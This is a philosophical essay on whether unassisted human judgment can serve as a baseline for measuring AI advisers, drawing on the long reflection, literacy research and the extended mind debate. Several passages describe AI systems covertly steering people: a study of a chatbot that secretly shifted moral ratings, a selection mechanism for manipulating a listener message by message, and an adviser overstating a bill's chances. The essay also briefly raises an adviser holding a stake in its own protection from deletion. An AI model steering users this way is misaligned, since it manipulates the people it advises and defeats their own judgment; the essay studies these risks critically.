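# Is Purely Unassisted Human Judgment a Coherent Baseline?

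## The proposal and the three jobs a baseline can do

Unassisted human judgment is judgment that people reach without outside help. Many people now consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems about what is right, fair or worth doing, so some philosophers and AI researchers want to know what humans would conclude without them. Those conclusions would serve as a baseline, meaning a condition to compare others against.

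Assistance, taken broadly, is any contribution to a judgment from outside the person judging, such as a book, an expert, a search engine or an AI system. A *purely* unassisted judgment would involve no assistance at all, while a judgment unassisted by AI may draw on every other source. People who want human conclusions reached without AI usually want only AI excluded, not all assistance. But much of the idea's appeal comes from the picture of humans thinking entirely for themselves, and it is far from clear that anyone has ever done that.

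### The long reflection

The question matters for a proposal about the far future by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They argue that once humanity is safe from extinction and comparable catastrophes, it should spend a long time working out what is actually of value before starting irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. They call this period the long reflection. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

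MacAskill argues mainly from history. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people's good life depended on it. People today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling, so it would be rash to spread those views across a galaxy. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the interviews in which MacAskill developed this argument. In one, he imagines perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what matters.

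In a 2018 interview from the same collection, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps devise new moral experiences, while humans keep the judgment about right and wrong. He left room for a gradual handover, possibly over a very long time. So this version of the long reflection already includes AI advisers, meaning AI systems that inform, argue with or recommend conclusions to people who are deliberating.

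Critics of the long reflection argue that humanity could hardly become that safe without first making large, irreversible choices about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, the same choices people were supposed to reflect on. If the critics are right, people can't make humanity safe first and do the philosophy afterwards, and they will make some of the most important decisions early, in a hurry, with whatever advice is available. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that people already go to AI systems for advice on how they should act.

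### AI advisers and steering

*AI as IA* (2025), a survey of using AI to improve human thinking, describes two of the best-known proposals by philosophers for a moral adviser. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagine an expert with more information and more capacity to process it than any human moral expert. Lara and Deckers instead prefer a Socratic partner whose questions push users to think more carefully for themselves.

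Any of these advisers would influence what people conclude, or there would be little point in having one. Steering is narrower, and means moving people's conclusions in a direction they would not accept if they understood how it was done. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note on how AI systems ought to give advice, has an example that shows the difference. A legislative aide writing a memo asks which health bills a senator should prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and that play well in her state. Ideally, the AI system first answers by those criteria, then openly and separately raises a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither but could matter enormously. The aide may well rewrite the memo as a result, and can see exactly how the AI system influenced it. An adviser that quietly overstated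 the pandemic bill's chances to get the same memo would be steering.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours each, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI system about something non-political. AI persuaders moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

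The advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers held an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Listeners' views shifted more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and they mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests that a single chat is unlikely to change a person's politics for long, but it is less reassuring about an adviser that someone consults every day, as in a long reflection. The AI systems in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, so the results are evidence of what an adviser could do, but little evidence of what a well-behaved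 one does.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied something closer to moral reflection, with a much smaller sample. Fifty-three people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale (a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, for instance) and then discussed the cases with chatbots. Without the participants' knowledge, one chatbot had instructions to push ratings above the midpoint down and ratings below it up. Severe ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.1, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The shifts were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot about as convincing and likeable as a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

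That last inference is indirect, since a person can notice a push and still like whoever is pushing. Also, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people are asked a second time. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. With so few participants, the experiment would be worth repeating, preferably with the chatbot also pushing towards the extremes.

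### Shielding deliberation

Someone who takes these results seriously might want to isolate human reflection. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), develops a version of this idea in an online post. He separates two activities that people normally do together. Deliberation is thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to each other and resolving disagreements. Competition is making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. Competition favours whichever views spread best, while deliberation is supposed to lead people to views they really believe.

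Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. People hand the competing over to AI systems that earn money, gather influence and keep them safe. Meanwhile they deliberate at their own pace, and once they know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence. If this works, the outcome of the deliberation hardly depends on the competition. People could instead stop competing until they finish deliberating, but that would mean halting even the economic development that might give one party an edge, and Christiano regards it as a tall order.

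The people behind Christiano's wall still talk to each other constantly. He thinks they have to, because other people bring experience and arguments that improve the result and help everyone stay sane. He admits that this creates a problem he has not solved. When two people deliberate together, persuasion can help them learn from each other, but each also has a motive to mislead the other or filter what the other hears. They could separate and think alone for a very long time, but then they would stop learning from each other.

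In another exchange, Christiano and the writer Wei Dai discussed what such manipulation might look like. Dai imagined an AI system that imitates a normal conversation about what one should do while always steering towards one conclusion. Christiano suggested a simple mechanism in which the attacker generates several messages that a human might plausibly send at that point, then sends the one that moves the listener furthest towards the conclusion. No single message need look odd, because a person could have written any of them, but over a long conversation the errors compound. The baseline in this example is a conversation whose lines nobody has selected for their effect, which is very different from a person thinking alone.

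In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai also objected to the whole plan, suggesting that human deliberation may have got as far as it did because of competition. On his account, today's norms of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, norms might drift at random or decay, with nothing to correct them. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread and permanent decay, though his post had already conceded that competition works as a sanity check on deliberation. Dai granted that direct evidence is hard to come by, since nobody can observe the far future. If Dai is right, shielding human judgment from competition changes it as well as protecting it, and people may reach worse conclusions than they would have without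 the shielding.

### Comparator, standard, fallback

Suppose a parliament convenes a panel of ordinary citizens and asks whether some AI systems deserve legal protection, say against deletion without good cause. The panel members can question an AI adviser. This arrangement is uncomfortable because the adviser may be one of the systems under discussion, its maker may have a financial stake in the answer, and no laboratory test will settle the matter. So the parliament convenes a second panel, which hears the same witnesses but works without AI. The parliament could want at least three things from this second panel.

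A baseline might serve as a comparator, used to measure how much an adviser changes someone's conclusions. Suppose a woman writes down which car she wants and what she will pay before she enters a showroom. If she drives off in something larger and more expensive, the note shows roughly how far she moved. It does not show that her first choice was right, since the salesman may have told her something useful about the brakes. Experimenters routinely use comparators. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, had some participants reflect with an AI partner and others do an "unassisted" written exercise. Formal models of influence also use a comparator, which is what would have happened had the AI system done nothing.

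Or the parliament might want a standard, a baseline whose conclusions have authority over others. A careful solicitor, for example, sees an elderly client without her children in the room and treats the wishes she states there as the ones that count, even if she told her son something different the week before. Under this use, whenever the two panels disagreed, the verdict reached without AI would win. MacAskill's wish to leave judgments of right and wrong to humans comes close to this, but he defends it mainly as a way to keep options open, which is a weaker claim than that humans on their own will judge better.

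The remaining possibility is that the baseline serves as a fallback, a capacity people maintain so that they can still judge if their advisers fail or prove untrustworthy. A driver who uses satellite navigation every day may still want to be able to find her way home when the phone dies. Her sense of direction need not be better than the phone's, only good enough, and it will not stay good enough without use. Writers on moral advisers have the same fear about moral skill. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a study of AI systems as moral assistants, warns that people who let AI make their moral decisions risk the atrophy of their moral faculties. If the parliament learned halfway through that a fault had skewed its adviser, it would be glad to have citizens who could carry on without the adviser.

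These uses are easy to confuse. Suppose the panel with the adviser votes for protection and the panel without it votes against. As a measurement, this suggests that the adviser made a difference, at least if the panels were large enough and similar enough to begin with. Someone who says the adviser led its panel astray is treating the other panel as a standard, and that needs a further argument, because the adviser might have led its panel to a consideration that the other panel missed.

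### What "coherent" can mean

One doubt about whether unassisted judgment is a coherent baseline is whether anyone can satisfy the condition. If "unassisted" means purely unassisted, a panel of citizens seems unlikely to qualify, since its members arrive with a language, an education and a lifetime of hearing other people's opinions.

Other doubts concern whether the description refers to one condition or many. "Without AI" could mean only that no chatbot is in the room. It could also rule out search engines that use AI to rank results, witnesses who prepared their testimony with an AI system, or panel members who discussed the question with a chatbot the previous weekend. Each reading gives a different panel, and the panels might not agree.

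A baseline can also be used as an authority that people are expected to defer to. Even if a parliament could assemble a panel that met one precise condition for being unassisted, that alone would not justify deferring to its verdict, because excluding a source does not by itself make a conclusion better. Anyone who wants people to defer to the panel has to explain how the excluded source would have made its conclusion worse, and why the remaining sources do not do the same.

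How much each doubt matters depends on the job. A comparator needs no authority, and it still works if there are many AI-free conditions, provided the researcher states which one she used, since the measured influence will vary with her choice. She does need people who are actually in that condition, or a good estimate of what they would conclude in it. Defenders of a standard might manage without such people, as physicists manage without frictionless planes, by arguing about what humans *would* conclude. But they have a serious problem if several conditions fit the description and lead to opposite verdicts, because they must then say which one to follow. A fallback needs actual people, possibly on short notice. They can use a mix of aids, as a driver may use a paper map, a road sign or a passer-by, so long as none of them depends on whatever has just failed.

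A second panel that reads newspapers and hears expert witnesses, but stops using chatbots while it deliberates, could therefore be a usable comparator. It might be a poor fallback if its members have lost the habit of working through hard questions themselves. It would be a standard only if someone could explain why excluding chatbots, but not newspapers or experts, gives people more reason to follow its verdict.

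## How far human judgment depends on language, schooling and other people

The parliament's second panel gives up only AI, so it may disappoint anyone hoping to learn what humans think entirely by themselves. A famous earlier figure had a similar hope, although he wanted something less extreme.

Immanuel Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) describes enlightenment as humanity's exit from an immaturity of its own making. Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. People bring it on themselves when they lack courage rather than understanding. Such people, in Kant's account, tell themselves "I have no need to think, if only I can pay," and rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for decisions about diet.

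Kant thought few people could escape immaturity alone, because nobody had ever let them practise using their own judgment. He thought a whole public could do it almost inevitably, provided its members were free to argue in print. Enlightenment therefore spreads through other people's writing. Kant objected to using books as a substitute for one's own judgment, not to reading them.

In a closing footnote to "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant explained that the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had just answered the same question in the same monthly. Kant would have held his own essay back if he had been able to get the issue, so he offered it as a test of how far two people's thoughts might agree by chance. Because he wrote it without reading Mendelssohn's answer, a reader could use it as a comparator, but his judgment was hardly purely unassisted. Both men had argued against making clergy swear to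 a fixed creed, a heated issue at the time, so any agreement between them might owe a good deal to the debates they shared.

An older worry is that relying on aids weakens people's own abilities. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing and promises that it will improve people's memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem to know a great deal while knowing little. Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions. An AI adviser can, but Thamus's complaint applies at least as well to advisers as to writing, because people who stop practising a skill may lose it as a fallback. Plato did not want people to rely on memory alone either. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole point out in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) that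 he also distrusted education that relied wholly on the spoken tradition of Homer.

### The dependence argument

Kant and Plato both allowed people some help, and a sceptic can argue that they had to. On this view, people rely on tools and on other people whenever they judge anything difficult, and without this assistance nothing would remain that we would call deliberation. "Purely unassisted human judgment" therefore refers to nothing, and nobody can use it as a baseline.

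The sceptic's argument is strongest if assistance includes help received long ago. A panel member who makes up her mind alone in a locked room still thinks in a language that other people taught her, with ideas such as "rights" that she did not invent. She might object that the language and ideas are now her own, as a swimmer's stroke is her own although somebody taught it to her. Whether things from outside, or even the tools a person uses, can become part of her mind is a separate dispute. Even if the language and ideas count as assistance, the sceptic still has to show that judgment depends on them as heavily as he claims, and that nothing worth calling judgment survives without them.

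It would be unethical to raise children without language to test how far judgment depends on it. But psychologists have compared how adults who never went to school reason with how schooled adults do.

### Syllogisms in Central Asia

The best-known comparison comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, when the state was collectivising farms and opening schools there. Luria writes in *The Making of Mind* that his team interviewed five groups. Illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves had little contact with these changes. The other three groups were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who had attended school briefly, and women at a teachers' college.

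Luria avoided standard tests, which he feared would puzzle people or make them suspicious. His team talked to villagers at length in tea houses and around campfires, often in groups, and slipped in the prepared problems as if they were riddles. Some problems were syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. Luria drew some of these from local experience. For example, the team told villagers that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. Other syllogisms were about places the villagers had never seen. In one, the team told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are.

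Many of the illiterate villagers would not answer. One man of 37 said there were different sorts of bears and that he had seen only a black one. The interviewer repeated the problem and asked what it implied. The man said that someone of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it could be believed, but that he had never seen one himself. A young Uzbek who was listening gave the expected answer, that the bears must be white. The older man replied, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

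In Luria's study, people with some schooling drew the expected conclusions from syllogisms at once. Luria thought the illiterate villagers made excellent judgments about matters of direct concern to them but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw inferences. If so, a form of reasoning that educated people take for granted depends on help from a school or something like it, which supports the dependence argument.

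Luria's account warrants caution because it quotes conversations and describes typical answers but gives no counts. His groups also differed in much more than schooling, since the people who had taken courses were often also running collective farms. In his 1976 foreword to Luria's book on the expeditions, Cole notes that Luria went partly to find evidence of the intellectual benefits of the new socialist order. Soviet critics still attacked the results in 1934, arguing that they could be read as an insult to the villagers. Cole's main disagreement with Luria is about interpretation. Luria thought people were acquiring new modes of thought, but Cole suspected they were applying modes they already had to an unfamiliar kind of conversation.

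Later experiments give Cole some support. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, tested illiterate, unschooled adults and adults with limited schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups fell back on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the researchers asked them to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. Both groups presumably had this ability already, since rewording the question was enough to bring it out.

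But rewording does not always work. For *How illiterates interpret syllogistic problems* (2007), Gustaaf Haan interviewed 23 illiterate adults on literacy courses in the Netherlands. Smita Sirker reports some of the percentages in *Why Look Beyond The Given Information*. Asked how many bottles are in a basket after someone puts in two of water and one of wine, 94% answered correctly, so most could reason about an imaginary basket. But when told that all "knufknufs" have a rattler and that Molly is a knufknuf, only 8% concluded that Molly has one, and 58% said they did not know. When Haan showed people three red boxes with a ball in each, closed and hid them, and brought one back, about 70% could tell him what was inside. All his initial hypotheses failed, including the idea that unfamiliar conventions explain the pattern. He eventually suggested that illiterate people may not combine two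 spoken statements to reach a conclusion that neither contains.

Haan's group was small, and the prompts differed. Listeners can tell from "on a distant planet" that their own experience cannot help, but they may not be able to tell this from a made-up word. Sirker and a colleague had a related problem in West Bengal when they told labourers that all "Jounga" men have a stick and that Narayan is a Jounga man. Some took Narayan to be the god of that name, and one answered that he carries a discus, a mace and a lotus.

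Researchers working with the Kpelle in Liberia found the same pattern in syllogisms as Luria. Some people would not say whether a Mr Smith was Kpelle because they had never seen him. Other parts of Luria's work seem less reliable. In *Do illiterates have illusions?*, Arunkumar, Van Paridon and colleagues (2021) revisited his claim that people who cannot read do not perceive visual illusions. They studied 161 participants in Chennai and call their study a "(non)replication".

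Schooling seems to make people more willing to accept a stranger's premises for the sake of argument. The man who would not guess about the bears was still reasoning, and he had a sensible rule about whom to believe.

### Reading without school

Luria's schooled groups had also begun learning to read, so his interviews cannot separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy. Scribner and Cole could separate them by studying the Vai of north-western Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read and write the script, which they learned from one another, without schools or professional teachers.

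Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks that other psychologists had used to support claims about the effects of literacy. Scores rose with years of formal schooling, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read.

The researchers then observed that Vai readers used their script mostly to write letters, with some writing as many as forty a month, and to keep records, such as lists of gifts at funerals. So Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who did not know it. Men who could write the script gave much fuller explanations, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They usually began with the type of game it was, just as good Vai letters begin with their purpose. Skilled readers of the script were also better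 at understanding sentences that a speaker had broken into separate syllables, which is roughly what reading Vai involves. But on every task, some people who could not read did as well as those who could.

The Vai findings fit the dependence argument only in part. Writing changed what people could do, but the gains stayed close to the activity they had practised. Schooling was more broadly associated with test scores, though the Vai were not randomly assigned to school and the tests resembled schoolwork. Scribner and Cole attributed this association to the amount of practice schools give people in treating a single problem as one instance of a general kind. They did not assume that people would carry this habit into situations unlike school.

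All these people could speak, so the studies reveal little about judgment without language. Communities with few number words come slightly closer to that condition, because they lack one part of language. Haan cites Gordon's 2004 research among the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, whose counting system amounts to "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many". Someone with only those words could not record or report that seventeen of thirty panel members favoured protecting AI systems. She might still see which side won by pairing off the raised hands and checking which side had some left over. We cannot tell from her vocabulary whether she lacks the idea of an exact number or only a way to express it.

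### Knowledge held on trust

Schooled adults also depend on other people for knowledge they have not checked themselves. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence and could not assess it if they tried. They know it because they trust people who have examined it. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence.

Kant's example of letting a doctor judge one's diet instead of thinking for oneself is questionable. A patient who refuses to do this until she can check the doctor's reasons may end up with a worse diet, and she will not be thinking any better. She can instead judge the doctor by asking whether other doctors agree, whether he has been right before, and whether he sells the pills he recommends. Luria's villager did something similar when he said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear. If this counts as thinking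 for oneself, then people can think for themselves while relying on many others. If it does not, hardly anyone thinks for themselves about medicine or how AI systems work.

### Taking help away from the panel

Suppose the organisers of the panel on legal protection for AI systems take away the members' sources of help one at a time, starting with AI. Members lose a source of patient explanations and a way to test their arguments. They can still read, question witnesses, argue and vote, as juries and parliaments did before chatbots existed.

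Without the internet, members cannot check a witness's claims overnight or search for views that the organisers left out. They can still do the job with the briefing pack, but whoever put it together has more influence over them. Removing one source of help can therefore increase the influence of those that remain.

Then the organisers take away all written material, including books, the pack and the members' own notes. The panel can still follow spoken evidence, ask a witness to repeat a point and agree on principles. It will struggle to compare two drafts of a law, or to remember on the fifth day exactly what someone said on the first. Thamus would tell the members to train their memories, though they have had no reason to do so until now.

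Losing the experts is a bigger problem. Members have no one to tell them how the systems work, or whether a system that objects to being deleted is expressing anything or just reproducing patterns from its training text. They can still conclude, for instance, that if a system can suffer, its owner needs a good reason to delete it. But they have little basis for deciding whether any system can suffer, so they cannot properly answer the parliament's question.

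If the organisers also forbid discussion, each member can rely only on her memory and conscience. She can compare cases, imagine herself in the system's place and notice when her views conflict. The parliament can still count the votes, but members no longer hear objections they hadn't thought of themselves. Christiano feared that people would lose this kind of learning by thinking alone.

The organisers can isolate people and take away their tools, but they cannot remove schooling from people who have had it, so they must recruit a different panel. People who never went to school can settle quarrels, weigh testimony and argue a case. Scribner and Cole mention disputation, hypothetical reasoning and storytelling among the accomplishments of people who cannot read. Some might refuse to reason from "suppose a machine could suffer", as the villager did with the bears, though the distant-planet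 experiment suggests that careful wording could avoid this.

Language is the last aid to be removed, and without it no one could put the question to the panel. People without language might still recoil from something that whimpers, or try to comfort it. That may or may not be a moral judgment, but it is not a verdict on legal protection against deletion without good cause. The sceptic is right that a purely unassisted panel could not be a comparator for anything the parliament wants to know. It would also be useless as a standard or a fallback.

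That conclusion covers only the far end of the range, though. No room is perfectly silent, yet audiologists can test hearing in a quiet one because the remaining noise is too faint to change the result. Similarly, if both panels speak the same language, went to similar schools and hear the same witnesses, the parliament can still measure what the AI adviser adds, despite the panels' dependence on these things. The choice of where to stop removing help may still be arbitrary, but that does not mean there is nowhere to stop.

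A fallback also requires only that people can judge with an intermediate level of assistance, provided that they practise at that level. If, as the Vai results suggest, skills are largely specific to the activity that builds them, a good general education may not be enough, and citizens who might one day have to deliberate without an adviser should sometimes practise doing so while they still have one.

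The comparison with a quiet room gives less support to using unassisted judgment as a standard. Hearing tests generally improve as the room gets quieter, but the panel did not improve as it lost access to books, experts and discussion.

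## Where a person's own judgment ends and assistance begins

The organisers took away the members' own notes along with the panel's books and briefing pack. A member might object that losing her notes is more like forgetting something than losing an adviser, because she wrote them herself and uses them as she uses her memory. If she is right, some things outside a person's head are not assistance.

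The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that external tools can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Philosophers now call this view the extended mind thesis.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about a third of that time. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players press the button to move a shape into position, but often also to find out whether it will fit, which they would otherwise work out in their heads.

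Now suppose a player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The implant and the button do the same job, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why it should matter that only the implant is inside her skull. They conclude that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. Later writers call this the parity principle.

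Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

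The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this claim about beliefs from the claim about processing and considers it more contentious. One could accept that the Tetris button is part of a player's thinking and still insist that all her beliefs are in her head. The claim about beliefs matters more here because the panel's verdict depends on what its members believe.

Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person looks up as one of her beliefs. They list four features of Otto's use of his notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They doubt that the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering. A book consulted once would probably not qualify. Nor would the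 internet, they wrote in 1998, unless its user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

Clark and Chalmers also discuss a rival view, which they call the Naked Mind. On this view, a person's real mind consists of the abilities she can always bring to a problem, whatever her surroundings. This is close to the idea of purely unassisted judgment. They have some sympathy with it, and they agree that the brain, perhaps together with the body, is worth studying separately. But they think reliability is what matters. A calculator she always carries can be as reliable as parts of her brain, since the brain also fails when she is asleep or drunk.

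So someone can accept the extended mind thesis and still want to know what people conclude without their tools, but she can't assume that the answer shows what they really think.

### A reward for trusting too easily

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a judgment he reaches by consulting it is unassisted. The same would be true of anyone using a tool that is well enough integrated into their thinking.

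The extended mind thesis has an awkward consequence for AI advisers. Suppose one panel member has asked the same chatbot about everything for years, always has it to hand and never doubts its answers. Another uses a chatbot once, to ask what a technical term means, and checks the answer with a witness. According to the thesis, the first has a better claim than the second to have used only their own judgment.

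Some defenders of moral advisers welcome something like this consequence. *AI as IA* discusses the worry that giving people finished moral conclusions does nothing to improve their own reasoning. One possible reply is that the adviser's reasoning is the user's own if the device has become part of his mind. But a user who can justify a choice only by repeating the device's explanation still seems to lack something that a thoughtful person has. As a better reply, the survey suggests that people can use advisers while still doing their own reasoning, and need not obey every recommendation.

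The requirement that Otto endorsed his entries in the past might avoid the awkward consequence. A user has not already accepted and stored a chatbot's answer to a new question, so the answer would not count as one of his beliefs until he had considered it. But Clark and Chalmers were least sure about this requirement. Without it, steering someone could directly alter part of his mind, as if a stranger had written a new address in Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe such an entry, but leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. An adviser that becomes part of its user's mind therefore has more opportunity to wrong him, even if its contributions no longer count as assistance.

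### Causes, parts and supports

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa are the best-known critics of the thesis, and their paper "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" is a chapter in Menary's 2010 collection, also called *The Extended Mind*. They object that something can cause thinking, or affect it constantly, without being part of it. Coffee may keep a panel member alert enough to follow the evidence, but nobody supposes that the coffee is part of their thinking. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) uses the usual name for the alleged mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected causally, the coupling/constitution fallacy.

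A defender can reply that Otto's notebook, unlike coffee, contains the information he acts on, and that he uses it as Inga uses her memory. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

However, a misprinted street map would also send a tourist to the wrong street, and the map is not part of the tourist's mind. To explain the difference, a defender has to appeal to Otto's constant use of the notebook and his automatic trust in it. Critics can agree that these make him unusually dependent on the notebook and still deny that any amount of dependence makes a tool part of someone. The two sides disagree about whether playing the right role is enough to make something part of a mind, or whether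 thinking also has some special nature that notebooks lack.

Itiel Dror and Stevan Harnad, in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008), doubt that the question has a principled answer. They think a mental state spread across a person and her tools is about as likely as a migraine spread across the US government. If "cognition" means the ability to do the kinds of things that thinkers like us do, plus whatever makes this possible, they say we can define it as widely or narrowly as we like. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this sort of complaint, arguing that their wider use of "belief" is better because it groups together things that explain behaviour in the same way. That is a reason for psychologists to use the word more widely, but it does not oblige a parliament to do so when it decides what its panel may bring into the room.

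The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposes instead that tools support the mind without being part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a similar but broader dispute. People who call cognition "embedded" agree with extended mind theorists that thinking relies heavily on its surroundings, but deny that any of those surroundings are parts of the thinker.

Sterelny's alternative suits this report's question. On his view, Otto's notebook is assistance, and so is a chatbot, however much its user trusts it. We can then say that Otto depends on his notebook more than most people depend on anything they write down, and ask separately whether he should have it with him. The view also doesn't reward credulity, because trusting a tool more doesn't make its contribution any less external.

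Clark does not treat a person and her tools as equal partners. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the debate, quotes him as saying that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The review questions this and suggests that the internet may allow the reverse, in which a machine's thinking extends into people. For example, if an AI system polled the panel and combined the answers into a verdict, it might be odd to describe the system as the members' tool.

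### Chatbots as extensions

A notebook contains what its owner put in it, whereas a chatbot can compose an argument that is new to its user. The parity principle alone might not rule out counting that argument as her own thinking, because if an equally good argument occurred to her, we would call it her thought. But chatbots meet the other conditions less well.

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information seeking with AI, Clark argued in 2025 that generative AI systems can in principle be extended parts of cognition. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that help people make sure that what they hand over improves rather than degrades their thinking. In the paper's examples, a researcher may have an AI system convert a unit or find a reference, which leaves the judgment with her, or she may let it decide which questions matter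 and what to conclude.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model tells them, because models have tended to sound confident whether or not they are right. A person who uses a model well therefore lacks Otto's automatic trust and fails to meet the original conditions for extended belief, so the model is "consulted, not extended". If the paper is right, good users of chatbots are receiving assistance, and only careless users could claim that the chatbot's answers are their own beliefs.

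This argument is more convincing for some questions than for others. People don't check a calculator's arithmetic, and they may reasonably come to trust an AI system that has converted units correctly a thousand times. But nobody has known answers against which to test an adviser on whether AI systems deserve legal protection. Automatic trust would be hardest to justify on the questions where the parliament wants to know what its citizens think.

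Margondai and colleagues prefer the concept of an "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. An AI extender increases what a person can do while she is using it, but she need not trust it automatically. Unlike a notebook or a calculator, it is capable in its own right and adapts to its user. This creates particular risks, including that the user becomes dependent on it or that somebody manipulates her through it.

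This resembles what philosophers call the second wave of extended mind theory. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that second-wave theorists don't require a tool to do the same job as some part of the brain. A tool may instead complement the brain, so that the two together do something neither would do alone. If a panel's organisers think of the AI system as an extender, they can ask the practical question of how members judge with it and without it, and they don't need to decide which is the true member.

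Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go much further than Clark and want AI researchers to model AI as a component of a person's own cognition. They argue that safety depends on designing the human and the AI system to regulate each other. On this view, taking away someone's AI adviser to find out what she thinks would be a little like covering one of her eyes to find out what she sees. But they also want humans to stay responsible for goals and value judgments, and they propose to measure how closely a person and an AI system are linked, partly by how far the person's conclusions diverge from the system's suggestions. To measure that divergence, a researcher must still be able to tell the person's conclusions from the system's.

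In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) ask whether ChatGPT is an assistant to its user or an extension of the user. They look for a position in between, and coin the term "midtended" for a relationship more intimate than people had with earlier tools.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy by connecting an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. An app searched the database for passages relevant to each question and gave them to the model. They asked whether the database plays the same role for Digital Andy as the notebook does for Otto.

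Two difficulties arose, both relevant to human users. One was that the model already knew a good deal about Clark's philosophy, so it could often answer without the database. Smart and colleagues compare this with an Inga who has a good memory but uses a notebook anyway. They see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's, as long as she really relies on it. So a panel member's ability to manage without her chatbot would not show that the chatbot is external to her thinking, though it would matter a great deal to a parliament that wanted a fallback.

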